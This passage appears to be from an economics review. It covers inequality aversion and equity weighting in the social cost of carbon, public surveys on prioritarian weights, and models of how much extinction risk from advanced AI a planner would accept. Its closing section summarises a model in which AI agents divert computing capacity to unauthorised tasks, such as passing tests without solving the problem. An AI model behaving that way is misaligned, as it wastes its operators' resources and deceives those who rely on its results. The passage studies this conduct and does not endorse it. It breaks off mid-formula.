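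The weights needed for this result are very unequal. At γ = 1.4, the utility of a person with a third of American consumption counts 21 per cent as much as an American's. Bressler and Heal (2022), in *Valuing Excess Deaths Caused by Climate Change*, show that adding up unweighted dollars across countries is equivalent to using these Negishi weights, even if the analyst doesn't intend to use them.

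Modellers had practical reasons for this approach. Governments were not going to equalise world incomes, and a model that recommended it would have offered little guidance on carbon. One group of modellers, quoted by Stanton, feared that climate change would be "drowned by the vastly larger problem of underdevelopment". The weights also lead to the same carbon price everywhere, which cuts emissions at the lowest cost in money. But Nordhaus wrote that if the existing distribution is ethically unacceptable, the maximisation is "purely algorithmic" and has no compelling normative properties.

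This is a reasonable defence of a model that predicts what markets would do, but many users of the models call the resulting carbon price optimal, which the defence does not support.

Stanton also objects that the method is inconsistent. The models apply diminishing marginal utility between generations, which reduces the value of damage to richer future people, but suppress it between regions, where it would increase the value of damage to poorer people today. From an American point of view, both choices lower the social cost of carbon. Someone who wanted to treat all dollars alike could maximise money instead of utility, an alternative Stanton lists. But γ would then be zero over time as well, and the discount rate would fall to ρ.

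Ruling out transfers does not require unequal weights either. *Optimal Carbon Prices in an Unequal World* keeps everyone's weight equal and adds the ban on transfers as a separate constraint. The planner can no longer move money but can still decide which countries should do most to cut emissions. Welfare is highest when the last tonne avoided costs the same amount of utility everywhere, so that p_i · c_i^(−γ) is equal across countries, where p_i is the carbon price in country i. The ratio of two countries' carbon prices is then

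p_i/p_j = (c_i/c_j)^γ

At γ = 1.4, a country with a third of American consumption should have a carbon price 21 per cent of the American one, which matches the ratio of $279 to $1,300 above. Different prices could push polluting industries into poorer countries, although charges on the carbon in imports would limit this.

In simulations with RICE, Nordhaus's regional model, this policy reduces total emissions by 21 per cent compared with the Negishi solution. The extra cuts in rich countries more than offset the smaller cuts in poor countries. If every country must have the same carbon price, equal weights raise that price by only about 15 per cent.

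The increase of 15 per cent is much smaller than the eightfold increase in GIVE, mainly because different people pay. The GIVE figure is the amount worth spending when the cost falls on a typical American. A uniform world price also imposes costs on Africans and Indians, and equal treatment raises the weight on those costs as well as on the damage. The uniform price therefore rises only if poorer countries would prefer a higher price than richer ones. In RICE it rises mostly because of Africa, which has the highest damage and the fastest population growth, and prefers a world price more than twice as high as the United States does.

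The Kaldor-Hicks compensation test is a common justification for ignoring inequality between countries. Bressler and Heal argue that this justification is weaker than it is for domestic policy, because no world tax authority exists to compensate people in Niger for American emissions. They also point out that climate economists usually measure damage in purchasing-power dollars, which adjust for lower prices in poor countries, but nobody can pay compensation in such dollars. Suppose a policy gives Americans $80 and costs people in a poor country $50 at market exchange rates. If prices there are half as high, the loss is $100 in purchasing-power dollars, and the policy fails the test by $20, even though the Americans could pay the $50 and keep $30.

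Negishi weights are not neutral even about climate change itself. Lang, Kotchen and Gordon (2026) show in *Coase Meets Negishi* that there are several efficient outcomes, depending on who has the right to the atmosphere. If countries have a right to pollute, those who benefit from emission cuts should pay for them, but if countries have a right to be free of pollution, the polluters should pay for both the cuts and the damage. Negishi weights correspond to a mixture of these two regimes without payments between countries. A modeller who wants to separate climate policy from global inequality therefore still has to decide who bears the cost of warming.

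The fiercest argument has been over how to value deaths. In 1995 a draft chapter for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, valued a death in a rich country at ten times a death in a poor one. India's environment minister called this "absurd and discriminatory", and the governments' summary implicitly rejected it. The values were based on what people would pay for their own safety. Zito Guerriero and colleagues cite a 2025 calculation by Bressler in which the same method makes one death in Ireland count as much as 76 in Niger. Valuing every death at the world average instead raises the social cost of carbon from $237 to $380. Applying equity weights can make it 50 times as high.

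### What studies do, and which value they could use

Economists weight countries by income less often than they used to. Zito Guerriero and colleagues examined a database of 515 studies with original estimates of the social cost of carbon. Almost 40 per cent of those published between 2000 and 2005 used some form of equity weighting, compared with less than 5 per cent of those published between 2020 and 2025. Most studies apply the utility function to average world consumption, so γ is positive between generations and effectively zero within each one. More than half of the studies since 2015 report results for only one discount rate.

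Governments have been less reluctant than academics to use equity weights. Britain's first official social cost of carbon, in 2002, included them with a γ of 1, and Germany's environment agency adopted the same γ.

Estimates of inequality aversion, γ, can guide the weighting of countries. *Inequality Aversion for Climate Policy*, by Del Campo, Anthoff and Kornek, collects 435 estimates from 24 studies, excluding those based only on saving or attitudes to risk. The estimates vary with the kind of decision studied. Income taxes and choices between whole income distributions mostly imply a γ between 1 and 2. Foreign aid and transfers from one identified person to another usually imply a value below 1.

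Del Campo and colleagues added new estimates of γ from foreign aid, which they treated as a leaky bucket. In a study of education in Zambia, 89 per cent of British aid and 94 per cent of American aid did not reach its intended purpose. A British donor who still thought the aid worthwhile must value a dollar in Zambia at about 9 times a dollar at home, and an American donor at about 17 times. Given the gap in consumption between each donor country and Zambia, this implies a γ of 0.54 for Britain and 0.65 for the United States.

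These figures are weak evidence about marginal utility. Donors may not have known how much was being lost, and those who did might have tolerated greater losses. As with the aid evidence in the British review, a low γ may also reflect a low weight on foreigners. The tax estimates have the opposite problem, because voters who accept high taxes to help their neighbours have not agreed to do the same for people abroad.

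Del Campo and colleagues do not recommend a single value. They think it unlikely that countries would accept a higher γ for climate policy than for other international policies, but find it ethically dubious to care less about inequality between countries than within them. This separates a forecast of what governments will agree to from a judgement about how much the damage matters. An analyst could use one γ for everybody and openly give foreigners a lower sector weight, which would at least show readers where the discount on foreigners' welfare comes from.

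### Separating the three roles

With a single γ, someone who wants to give poor countries more weight must also accept a higher discount rate and a stronger dislike of risk. Anthoff and Emmerling remove the first of these links by using one parameter between countries, γ_S, and another over time, γ_T. For each year they calculate the world's equally distributed equivalent E_t from countries' consumption, using γ_S. They then apply CRRA utility with γ_T to these equivalents and add up the years. A dollar of damage in country i and year t has the weight

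(R/c_it)^γ_S × (E_t/E_0)^(γ_S − γ_T) / (1+ρ)^t

The new formula includes both usual methods as special cases. If the two parameters are equal, the middle factor is 1 and the formula reduces to the standard one. If γ_S is zero, only average world consumption matters, as in most published studies.

Separating γ_S from γ_T lets analysts base each on suitable evidence, such as taxes or aid for γ_S and saving for γ_T. Anthoff and Emmerling's central value for γ_S is 0.7, close to the estimates from aid. At that value, weighting raises the social cost of carbon by a factor of about 2.5 from an American perspective, roughly a third of the increase that Prest and colleagues found at 1.4. The separation also makes the U-shape easier to interpret, because analysts can vary the discounting of richer generations without changing the aversion to inequality between countries.

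Using separate values of γ between people (γ_S) and over time (γ_T) has drawbacks beyond the extra parameter. Suppose a person in 2080 is exactly as poor as a person today, while the world's equally distributed equivalent has doubled. With γ_S = 0.7 and γ_T = 1.4, a dollar to the later person counts 38 per cent less, even without any impatience, only because other people have become richer. Under the Treasury's old values, which set the higher γ between people, the later dollar would count more. The analyst also can no longer ignore unaffected sectors. Valuing a flood in Mozambique in 2080 requires a forecast of consumption in every other country that year.

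Forecasts of inequality also affect the carbon price. Van der Ploeg, Groom and Emmerling (2023), in *The Social Cost of Carbon with Intragenerational Inequality and Economic Uncertainty*, derive a formula for the social cost of carbon that allows for inequality within generations and uncertain growth. It separates aversion to risk from aversion to inequality within generations and between them. They find that the social cost of carbon is lower if growth reduces inequality within generations.

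The argument for a single γ is that an extra dollar should count the same for two people with the same consumption, whether they live in different countries, centuries or possible futures. Del Campo and colleagues find this view appealing. Those who prefer separate parameters can reply that the three comparisons are morally different, because a gamble may leave the same person better or worse off, while inequality always involves different people.

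## What the British public says about unequal life satisfaction

Even when comparing two people alive in the same year, one γ can combine two judgements. The first is that an extra pound adds less to a rich person's wellbeing than to a poor person's. The second is that an extra unit of wellbeing is worth more when it goes to someone who has little of it. A person who thinks a pound should count four times as much for someone on half the income may hold either judgement, or some of both.

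Evidence can help to show how much wellbeing a pound buys, but whether the wellbeing of the worse off should count for more is a moral question. The philosopher Derek Parfit called the view that it should the Priority View, and most philosophers now call it prioritarianism. Parfit (1991) explains in *Equality or Priority?* that utilitarians also tend to favour the badly off, but only because the badly off are usually easier to help. Prioritarians favour them even when they are harder to help.

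To give this priority a number, one can apply the CRRA formula to each person's wellbeing U instead of their consumption:

W = Σ U_i^(1−α)/(1−α)

An extra unit of wellbeing then counts in proportion to U^(−α). At α = 0 every unit counts the same, which is utilitarianism.

Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, puts rough figures on a choice that the philosopher Thomas Nagel described. A family can move to a city, where a disabled child would get better treatment, or to a suburb, where the child's healthy sibling would flourish. The healthy child has a wellbeing of 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, while the disabled child has 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. The total is higher in the suburb, so a utilitarian moves there. A prioritarian chooses the city only if α is above about 1.88, so a prioritarian can give the worse off a good deal of priority and still choose the suburb.

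The best argument for prioritarianism comes from cases where the happier person would gain slightly more. If a clinic can raise either a contented patient's wellbeing from 8 to 9.1 or a miserable patient's from 2 to 3, a utilitarian must treat the contented one, which many people find hard to accept. Prioritarians can object without claiming that inequality is bad in itself. That claim awkwardly implies that blinding the sighted would be in one way an improvement, even if it helped nobody. For prioritarians, only absolute levels of wellbeing matter. Parfit compares the worse off to people at high altitude, who would find it just as hard to breathe if nobody lived lower down.

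Utilitarians can reply that our intuitions about such cases may come from everyday experience with money, which does more good among the poor, and that their theory already accounts for this. Their best argument concerns risk. Suppose everyone in a town can have either a wellbeing of 4.2 for certain or an even chance of 1 or 9. The gamble averages 5, and if the scale measures what people rationally want for themselves, they all prefer it. But at α = 0.5, a town with half its people at 1 and half at 9 is only as good as one with everybody at 4. A prioritarian who judges final outcomes would therefore refuse the gamble against everyone's wishes. This violates the Pareto principle for risky prospects, which Harsanyi's theorem relies on. The prioritarian can answer that half the town will end up miserable, and that having had good prospects is little comfort to them. Philosophers still disagree.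 McCarthy, in *The Priority View*, defends the principle that it matters more to benefit the worse off, but argues that the priority view fails.

### Asking for the weights directly

Parfit left it to our judgement how much priority to give people who are worse off. Layard and Oparina (2026) put that question to the public in *What is the public's social welfare function?* In August 2025, YouGov surveyed 2,068 UK adults, who first rated their own lives from 0 to 10 on the standard life satisfaction question. They then judged how important it is to raise somebody else by one point from different starting levels. The survey fixed the value of going from 2 to 3 at 100, and respondents gave each higher step a value between 0 and 100.

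| Step | Median answer | Value implied by α = 0.48 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | 100 (fixed) | 100 |
| 3 to 4 | 83 | 82 |
| 4 to 5 | 80 | 72 |
| 5 to 6 | 72 | 64 |
| 6 to 7 | 69 | 59 |
| 7 to 8 | 60 | 55 |
| 8 to 9 | 50 | 51 |
| 9 to 10 | 49 | 49 |

−α is the slope of a straight line when both quantities are in logarithms, as −γ is for consumption. Layard and Oparina fitted this line to all the answers except the fixed one, using a method that follows the median respondent, and got an α of 0.48. Social welfare is then roughly the sum of the square roots of people's life satisfaction. The formula matches the medians at both ends of the scale but is up to ten points too low in the middle (last column of the table). Fitting the mean instead gives an α of 0.62.

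Policy evaluations based on life satisfaction usually count every one-point gain equally, so even a moderate α can change their results. In Layard and Oparina's illustration, one policy raises 1,000 people from 2 to 3 and another, at the same cost, raises 1,500 people from 8 to 9. Equal weighting favours the second policy, but the median weights value the first at 100,000 and the second at 75,000. The ranking reverses at an α of about 0.3.

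The questions made no sense at all to 21 per cent of respondents, whose α was −0.10. Among those who found the questions completely clear, α was 0.61. Layard and Oparina infer that 0.48 may understate the public's aversion to inequality, since confused people tended to give every step the same value. That is plausible, but a convinced utilitarian would also give identical values. Dropping the confused respondents would also make the sample less representative, because people with more education found the questions clearer.

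Happier people gave less priority to the unhappy. Respondents who rated their own lives at 10 had an α of 0.14, compared with more than 0.5 among those at 4 or below. Other differences were smaller:

- α was 0.55 among people under 35 and 0.36 among those aged 55 and over, though this gap nearly disappears in the fit that follows the mean.
- Men had a higher α than women, at 0.49 against 0.38.
- People who had given money to charity had a higher α than those who had not, at 0.49 against 0.36.
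- Households on £60,000 or more had an α of 0.54, and those below £20,000 had 0.44.

The income result is surprising, because richer people in earlier studies were less averse to income inequality. It may be partly because better-paid people tend to have more education and so understood the task better. The four nations of the UK did not differ significantly.

### Asking through gambles

Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025), in *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, found that 300 UK adults gave much stronger priority to the worse off. Participants read descriptions of five lives, which they typically rated at 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. They then chose between a guaranteed life and a gamble on a better or worse one. In one set of questions, the gamble was a medical decision about their own life. In another, they acted as a policymaker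 and chose between the same outcome for everybody and a policy that would make most people better off and some worse off. The policy would affect them too, but they did not know whether it would make them better or worse off.

The chance of the worse outcome started at one in two and fell until the participant accepted, to a minimum of one in a million. If someone is indifferent when this chance is p, a fall to the worse life matters (1−p)/p times as much to them as a rise to the better one. Excluding gambles that involved death, the median ratio was 2.2 for participants' own lives and 4.0 for society. Someone who refuses even odds but accepts a one-in-five chance of the worse life has a ratio of 2.2, which represents only mild caution.

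A ratio of 4 means that each two-point step up the scale is worth a quarter of the step below it. If going from 2 to 4 counts as 100, going from 8 to 10 counts as about 2, compared with more than 50 in Layard and Oparina's survey. No single α fits the gambles, because a constant ratio of 4 corresponds to an α of about 2.5 near the bottom of the scale and more than 5 near the top.

Cooper and colleagues also calculated the equally distributed equivalent of life satisfaction in Britain, where the average is 7.45. Based on the policymaker choices, it was 6.5 or 5.7, depending on how they combined participants' answers. Complete equality would therefore be worth giving up 0.9 or 1.8 points of average life satisfaction. With an α of 0.48 and a similar distribution, it would be worth giving up only about 0.1 points.

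Part of the difference may arise because people often overweight small probabilities, treating a remote risk as much more likely than it is. They would then refuse gambles that their own values favour. When Cooper and colleagues corrected for a typical degree of overweighting, the largest sacrifice fell from 1.8 points to 0.7. The correction is uncertain because researchers have not measured how people weigh probabilities below 1 per cent.

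The gambles separate caution about one's own life from concern about inequality. 73 per cent of participants were more cautious for society than for themselves, whereas Harsanyi argued that a person who does not know their place in society should make the same choice for both. The extra caution looks like priority for the worse off, though it could also come from uncertainty about what other people want. The answers had no significant relationship with participants' politics, perhaps because questions about life satisfaction do not remind people of the familiar arguments about tax and income.

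The personal gambles also raise a doubt about whether all of the 0.48 is priority for the worse off. Layard and Oparina assume that the points on the life satisfaction scale are equally spaced in wellbeing. But people may avoid risks to their own life satisfaction because the step from 2 to 4 improves a life more than the step from 8 to 10. If so, a utilitarian would also give the lower step more weight, and some of the 0.48 would reflect the scale's uneven spacing.

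### Why the method matters so much

Estimates based on income show the same gap. Layard and Oparina report that questions about taking money from a richer person and giving part of it to a poorer one usually imply a curvature between 0.1 and 0.5. Choices between whole societies, one richer and the other more equal, imply values from 1 to over 3. The Finnish survey that Gaspar and colleagues cite found both patterns among the same people, so differences between samples cannot fully explain the gap.

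Fleurbaey and Zambrano (2025), in *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion*, suggest two reasons why leaky-bucket questions give low values of γ. People dislike waste, so the leak may put them off. Analysts may also apply the formula for tiny transfers to large ones, which underestimates γ, as it would for Okun's 60 per cent leak. Suppose a scheme takes £2 from someone on £100 for every £1 it gives to someone on £50, until both have £66.70. Approving of this scheme requires a γ of at least 2, but the tiny-transfer formula implies only 1.

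The two British studies of life satisfaction also used questions about different moral situations. In Layard and Oparina's question, everyone affected gains, while in the policymaker gambles some people end up worse off so that others can gain. Many people think it worse to harm someone than to fail to help them. The lower figure may therefore suit a decision about who gets a new service, and the higher one a decision about a reform that leaves some people worse off. The estimates differ more between the two questions than between any age or income groups, so a government that adopted one survey's figure would mostly be adopting the researchers' choice of question.

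### How the two curvatures combine

An analyst who has a γ for consumption and an α for wellbeing needs the total curvature to calculate distributional weights. Let utility be c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), with γ below 1. An extra pound raises social welfare by u(c)^(−α) · u′(c), which is proportional to

c^(−α(1−γ)) · c^(−γ)

so the total curvature is γ + α(1−γ). With γ = 0.5 and α = 0.48 this is 0.74. The two numbers do not simply add up to 0.98, because at γ = 0.5 a 1 per cent rise in consumption raises utility by only half a per cent, and α applies to that smaller rise.

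This calculation leaves out the "−1" in the CRRA formula, which puts zero utility at zero consumption. The constant now matters even for a fixed population, because α depends on the ratio between one person's wellbeing and another's, and a ratio requires a true zero. With logarithmic utility, the analyst has to choose a consumption level c0 at which wellbeing is zero. Utility is then ln(c/c0), and the total curvature is

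1 + α/ln(c/c0)

The table shows the effect of c0 when α is 0.48.

| Zero point c0 | Total curvature at £15,000 | Total curvature at £30,000 | Value of £1 at £15,000 (£1 at £30,000 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1,000 | 1.18 | 1.14 | 2.23 |
| £5,000 | 1.44 | 1.27 | 2.53 |
| £10,000 | 2.18 | 1.44 | 3.23 |

Without priority for the worse off, the last column would be 2 in every row. The public's α hardly changes the weights when the zero point is £1,000, but changes them a great deal when it is £10,000. The formula also fails for anyone at or below the zero point. Kaplow (2003), in *Concavity of Utility, Concavity of Welfare, and Redistribution of Income*, objects to the common assumption that curvature in utility and curvature in the welfare function play symmetric roles. The first affects the value of redistribution directly, while the second has a subtler effect that is sometimes not very significant.

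For γ above 1 a similar formula applies:

γ + α(γ−1)/((c/c0)^(γ−1) − 1)

At the wellbeing-based estimate of 1.32 for Britain, somebody on ten times the zero point has a total curvature of 1.46.

The life satisfaction scale has the same problem. Cooper and colleagues cite a 2018 study whose participants rated death as about equal to a life at 2 out of 10. If wellbeing is zero at 2 instead of 0, the same fall in the median weights, from 83 to 49, implies an α of about 0.27 instead of 0.48.

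### The largest acceptable sacrifice

Fleurbaey and Zambrano propose another way for people to find their own curvature. Ana and Ben have the same income y, and Ben's income could grow without limit if Ana gave up some of hers. How much could one justifiably take from her? Social welfare stays the same if

u(a) + u(b) = 2u(y)

where a and b are their new incomes. When γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling, which one can set to zero by leaving out the constant. As Ben's income grows, u(b) approaches zero, and the equation becomes a^(1−γ) = 2y^(1−γ). Ana's income can therefore fall towards, but never below,

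a = 2^(−1/(γ−1)) · y

With two people gaining instead of one, the 2 becomes a 3.

| γ | Share of income Ana keeps if one person gains | If two people gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 or less | 0% | 0% |
| 1.25 | 6% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 11% |
| 2 | 50% | 33% |
| 3 | 71% | 58% |

At γ = 0.5, quadrupling Ben's income is enough to justify taking everything Ana has. At γ = 1, multiplying his income by a hundred justifies taking 99 per cent of hers. Fleurbaey and Zambrano find such sacrifices hard to defend and conclude that γ must be above 1.

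The test makes a low γ look bad, but even a high γ lets Ana lose most of her income if enough people gain. With 99 people in Ben's position, she keeps 1 per cent of her income at γ = 2 and 10 per cent at γ = 3. Someone who would never allow this is probably thinking of Ana's rights, which no curvature parameter can represent. Fleurbaey and Zambrano also expect their question to produce higher values of γ than the leaky bucket does, because Ana's loss is so prominent.

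They would like to protect a larger share of low incomes than of high ones. Combining logarithmic utility with α, as in the previous calculation, does this when α is above 1. At α = 2, Ana's income can fall no lower than √(y·c0). If c0 is £10,000, she keeps at least half of an income of £40,000 and at least a third of an income of £90,000. At the public's α of 0.48, her income could fall all the way to c0.

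The test shows how much the two British studies differ on life satisfaction. Suppose Ana and Ben are both at 5, and Ben could rise to 10. With an α of 0.48, Ana could fall to 1.7 before social welfare dropped below its starting level. With the median ratio from the policymaker gambles, she could fall only to 4.0.

### Who should choose the function?

Economists have mostly chosen the welfare function themselves. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, worries that the functions they study are often remote from what people want, and that people want different things. Harsanyi and Rawls each claimed to know what all rational people would agree to if they did not know their place in society. Harsanyi thought they would maximise average utility, and Rawls thought they would protect the worst off. Their disagreement makes it hard to see how either could speak for everyone. Manski adds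 that a democracy has no planner outside society, and that its political process need not maximise any welfare function.

Manski wants researchers to learn people's preferences by asking them to choose between hypothetical policies, because ordinary behaviour reveals little about which distribution they prefer. A person who would vote for a more equal society has no reason to save or insure differently, since their own choices barely affect the overall distribution. Saving and insurance data may therefore help to estimate γ, but they cannot reveal α. Until better surveys exist, Manski suggests working out the best policy under several assumptions about what people prefer.

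People's preferences may not fit the CRRA formula. *Utilitarian or Quantile-Welfare Evaluation of Social Welfare?* (2025) ranks policies by a quantile of wellbeing, such as the median, instead of a sum. No value of α reproduces the median rule, under which changes among the worst off don't count unless they change the median.

Researchers who ask the public must also decide how to combine the answers. Layard and Oparina prefer the median, on the principle that the median voter should decide. The choice changes the ranking in one of Parfit's examples, in which half of humanity is at 100 and half at 200, neither half knows the other exists, and the alternative is for everyone to be at 145. At the median-based α of 0.48, the unequal world is as good as one with everyone at 145.9, so it ranks higher than the alternative. At the mean-based α of 0.62, it is only as good as one with everyone at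 144.7, so it ranks lower.

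## Economic models of advanced AI: growth against extinction risk

If γ is 1 or less, a planner can justify taking almost everything Ana has, provided Ben gains enough. The value of γ also determines how large a risk of human extinction a planner would accept in return for economic growth. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) models this choice for advanced artificial intelligence (AI). While the AI runs, everyone's consumption grows very fast, but each year it has a small chance of killing everybody. The planner chooses how long to run it.

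Jones assumes growth of 10 per cent a year, five times the American average of the past 150 years, and an extinction risk of 1 per cent a year, a figure made up for illustration. To keep the mathematics simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and risk arrive at once. Running the AI for T years multiplies consumption by e^(0.1T), and humanity survives with probability e^(−0.01T). If it survives, consumption stays at the new level for ever.

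### When to stop

Let death count as zero utility. Another year of AI raises consumption by a fraction g, which is worth g·c·u′(c), and destroys u(c) with probability δ. The planner should therefore continue as long as

u(c) / (c·u′(c)) < g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at 6 for the United States today, because a year of life is worth about $250,000 and consumption per person is about $40,000. The right side is 10% / 1% = 10. So the planner runs the AI until people are rich enough that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

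If c is consumption relative to today's level, utility and the value of a year of life both equal 6 + ln c at γ = 1. They reach 10 when ln c = 4, when consumption has risen 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 33 per cent.

At γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c and the value of a year of life is 7c − 1. This value reaches 10 when c = 11/7, so the planner stops after consumption has risen by 57 per cent. The table shows Jones's results for γ = 1, 2 and 3, and results from the same formula for the values of γ used in the British review and the American circular.

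| γ | Consumption when the planner stops (today = 1) | Years of use | Extinction risk accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.6 | 40 | 33% |
| 1.25 | 3.8 | 13.5 | 13% |
| 1.4 | 2.6 | 9.6 | 9% |
| 2 | 1.57 | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 | 2.4 | 2% |

The 40-year plan illustrates why the answers differ so much. Today's utility is 6 at both γ = 1 and γ = 2, and the plan offers a 67 per cent chance of a 55-fold rise in consumption. At γ = 1 that rise lifts utility to 10, so the plan's expected utility is 6.7, which beats 6. At γ = 2 it lifts utility only to 6.98, because utility cannot exceed 7. Expected utility is then 4.7, so the plan is much worse than doing nothing.

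The size of the risk can matter as much as γ. If the annual risk is 2 per cent, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so no planner with a γ of 1 or more would start.

If γ is 0.9 or lower, the value of a year of life never rises above 10, however rich people become. A planner who faces an annual risk of 1 per cent then never stops, and extinction becomes almost certain. At γ = 0.5, this holds even with an annual risk of 2 per cent.

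### What it is worth to be alive

Jones adds a constant ū to the utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ)/(1−γ)

A constant added to utility doesn't affect the ranking of policies when the same people live under every policy. Here people receive it only if they survive, so the planner multiplies it by the survival probability, which depends on the choice of T.

Without an added constant to set the value of life relative to death, CRRA utility gives absurd results. At γ = 2, utility would be −1/c, which is below the zero assigned to death, so the planner would prefer extinction. The usual "−1" in the CRRA formula does not solve the problem. With today's consumption as the unit, it makes today's utility exactly zero, the same as death, so the planner would accept any risk short of certain death for a little growth.

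The formula does not determine ū, so Jones estimates it from what people pay for safety. Dividing a value of a statistical life of about $10 million by the 40 years a 40-year-old has left gives the $250,000 per year. Jones sets ū separately for each γ so that a year of life is always worth six years of consumption. If a year of life were worth only three years of consumption, the planner would accept a 50 per cent risk at γ = 1 and nearly 10 per cent at γ = 2.

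Most of the labour-market estimates in Viscusi's review were already hard to reconcile with the American γ of 1.4. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, they imply a γ between about 0.3 and 0.5. A planner with a γ that low would run the AI until almost nobody could expect to survive. Few people would accept that conclusion, and it seems more sensible to doubt that we can use the pay workers demand for small risks to decide how much risk to take with everyone's life.

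### Infinite wealth and longer lives

In a second model, the planner decides only once whether to adopt the AI, which either kills everyone immediately or raises growth from 2 to 10 per cent a year. Jones also considers a singularity, in which consumption becomes infinite at once, and a version in which the AI halves the death rate from other causes. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth taking in each case.

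| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

At γ = 2, infinite consumption raises utility only from 6 to 7. If people would otherwise stay at today's consumption forever, infinite consumption would be worth an extinction risk of up to one in seven, or 14 per cent. The actual limit is half that, because ordinary growth would raise utility part of the way to 7 anyway.

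Jones told Stanford GSB Insights (2024) that growth of 10 per cent a year would be "just as good as a singularity". That is nearly true at γ = 2, but when γ is close to 1, the singularity justifies a far larger extinction risk than 10 per cent growth does. The planner may accept a large risk even when utility has a ceiling. At γ = 1.25, the ceiling is 10, well above today's 6, and the planner would accept a 32 per cent risk of extinction for infinite consumption.

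Longer lives change the answer because the ceiling applies to utility per year, not to the number of years. Jones assumes a death rate of 1 per cent a year and discounts the future by another 1 per cent, so a person can expect the equivalent of 50 undiscounted years. Halving the death rate raises this to 67. Even with no growth, that would justify a 25 per cent risk of extinction.

If the planner hardly discounts the future, the same improvement in survival justifies an extinction risk of more than 90 per cent in the singularity case, even at γ = 3. This result relies on a constant birth rate. Fewer deaths then make the population grow permanently faster, and the planner counts the additional people. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, Jones finds that doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50 per cent.

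### What a planner would pay for safety

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach much more cautious conclusions in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They study an AI that takes over running the economy. In one case, it raises growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year, unless its goals conflict with human survival, in which case everybody dies immediately. The second column of the table shows the largest risk their planner would accept with an impatience rate of 3 per cent. The other columns follow from their formulas.

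| γ | Largest acceptable risk | Implied value of a year of life, in years of consumption | Largest acceptable risk if that value is 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 11 | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 430 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 47,000 | 8% |

The difference from Jones comes mainly from the constant in the utility function. Growiec and Prettner use the formula with the "−1" and measure consumption in multiples of subsistence, so utility is zero at subsistence. They point out that consumption must stay above this level for life to be better than death, and that the normalisation keeps the results from depending on the currency. But the subsistence level then determines how much life is worth. Their results imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence, which would mean an American could survive on about a dollar a year.

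This hardly matters at γ = 1, because the logarithm of 47,000 is 10.8. At γ = 2 it makes one year of life worth 47,000 years of consumption, which nobody's behaviour supports. If a year of life is set at six years of consumption for every γ, greater curvature still makes the planner more cautious, but the planner accepts a risk of 8 or 16 per cent rather than insisting on near-perfect safety.

Growiec and Prettner also calculate what the planner would pay to remove the risk. At γ = 1, giving up a fixed share of consumption every year costs the same amount of utility in each year, so the largest acceptable share has a simple formula:

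1 − exp(−p·(ln C₀ + g/ρ))

where p is the risk, C₀ is today's consumption in multiples of subsistence, g is growth with AI and ρ is the rate of impatience. For a 10 per cent risk this gives 1 − exp(−0.1 × (10.8 + 10)), or 87.5 per cent of consumption, every year for ever. The payment would be very painful at first. But with growth of 30 per cent a year, it amounts to living about seven years behind the path that consumption would otherwise follow.

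For γ above 1, they report that the planner would either reject the AI or give up almost all consumption to make it safe. This result also depends on the implied value of life. If a year of life is worth six years of consumption, the planner would give up about 80 per cent of consumption at γ = 1, 91 per cent at γ = 1.5 and 88 per cent at γ = 2. The curvature parameter therefore strongly affects how much risk is acceptable, but it has little effect on how much consumption the planner would give up to remove a 10 per cent risk in an economy that grows this fast.

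*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) gives a smaller and more practical estimate. Avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's output. If the danger is spread over two decades, spending 5 per cent of national income a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the cases Jones considers, spending at least 1 per cent a year is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. Growiec and Prettner's formula gives 19 per cent a year for a risk of the same size, but their planner is buying complete safety in a much richer world.

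### Whose attitude to risk?

Growiec and Prettner consider a γ of 1.5 realistic for most people. They interpret values of 1 or less as the outlook of the few political leaders and AI company heads who may end up deciding for everyone, and whose careers suggest unusually low aversion to existential risk. Jones (2025) similarly suggests in the talk slides *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* that entrepreneurs may not be very risk-averse.

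This may help explain why someone would take the gamble, but it does not justify using their γ in a welfare sum meant to count everybody. The decision to build a risky AI does not show that a person has a low γ, either. Growiec and Prettner note that competition from other companies or countries may also make leaders feel they have to go ahead, and a cautious person could make the same choice if they expected a rival to build the AI anyway.

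Even an accurate measure of people's attitudes to risk might be the wrong value to use for γ. Growiec and Prettner warn that their formula uses one parameter both for how people spread consumption over time and for how much extinction risk humanity should accept, and that nobody knows how the two are related. Jones points out that the planner treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a one-in-ten chance that everybody dies, because each person's risk is the same in both cases. Many people think extinction is worse, which would call for more caution at any γ.

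### Misaligned AI in a competitive market

Some results about AI risk do not depend on γ. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models firms whose AI agents divert some computing capacity from useful work to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The more capacity the agents divert in total, the more likely a common loss becomes. This loss destroys part of the economy's output but kills nobody, so the value of being alive does not enter the model.

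Pinter mostly uses logarithmic utility for households, which simplifies how investors value a firm's dividends. If the loss halved everyone's income, a dividend would also halve, but each pound would be worth twice as much because people would be poorer. The two effects cancel, so neither the probability nor the size of the loss affects what investors will pay for a given claim on dividends.

For other values of γ, the value of the claim is proportional to

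(1 − q) + q·s^(1−γ)

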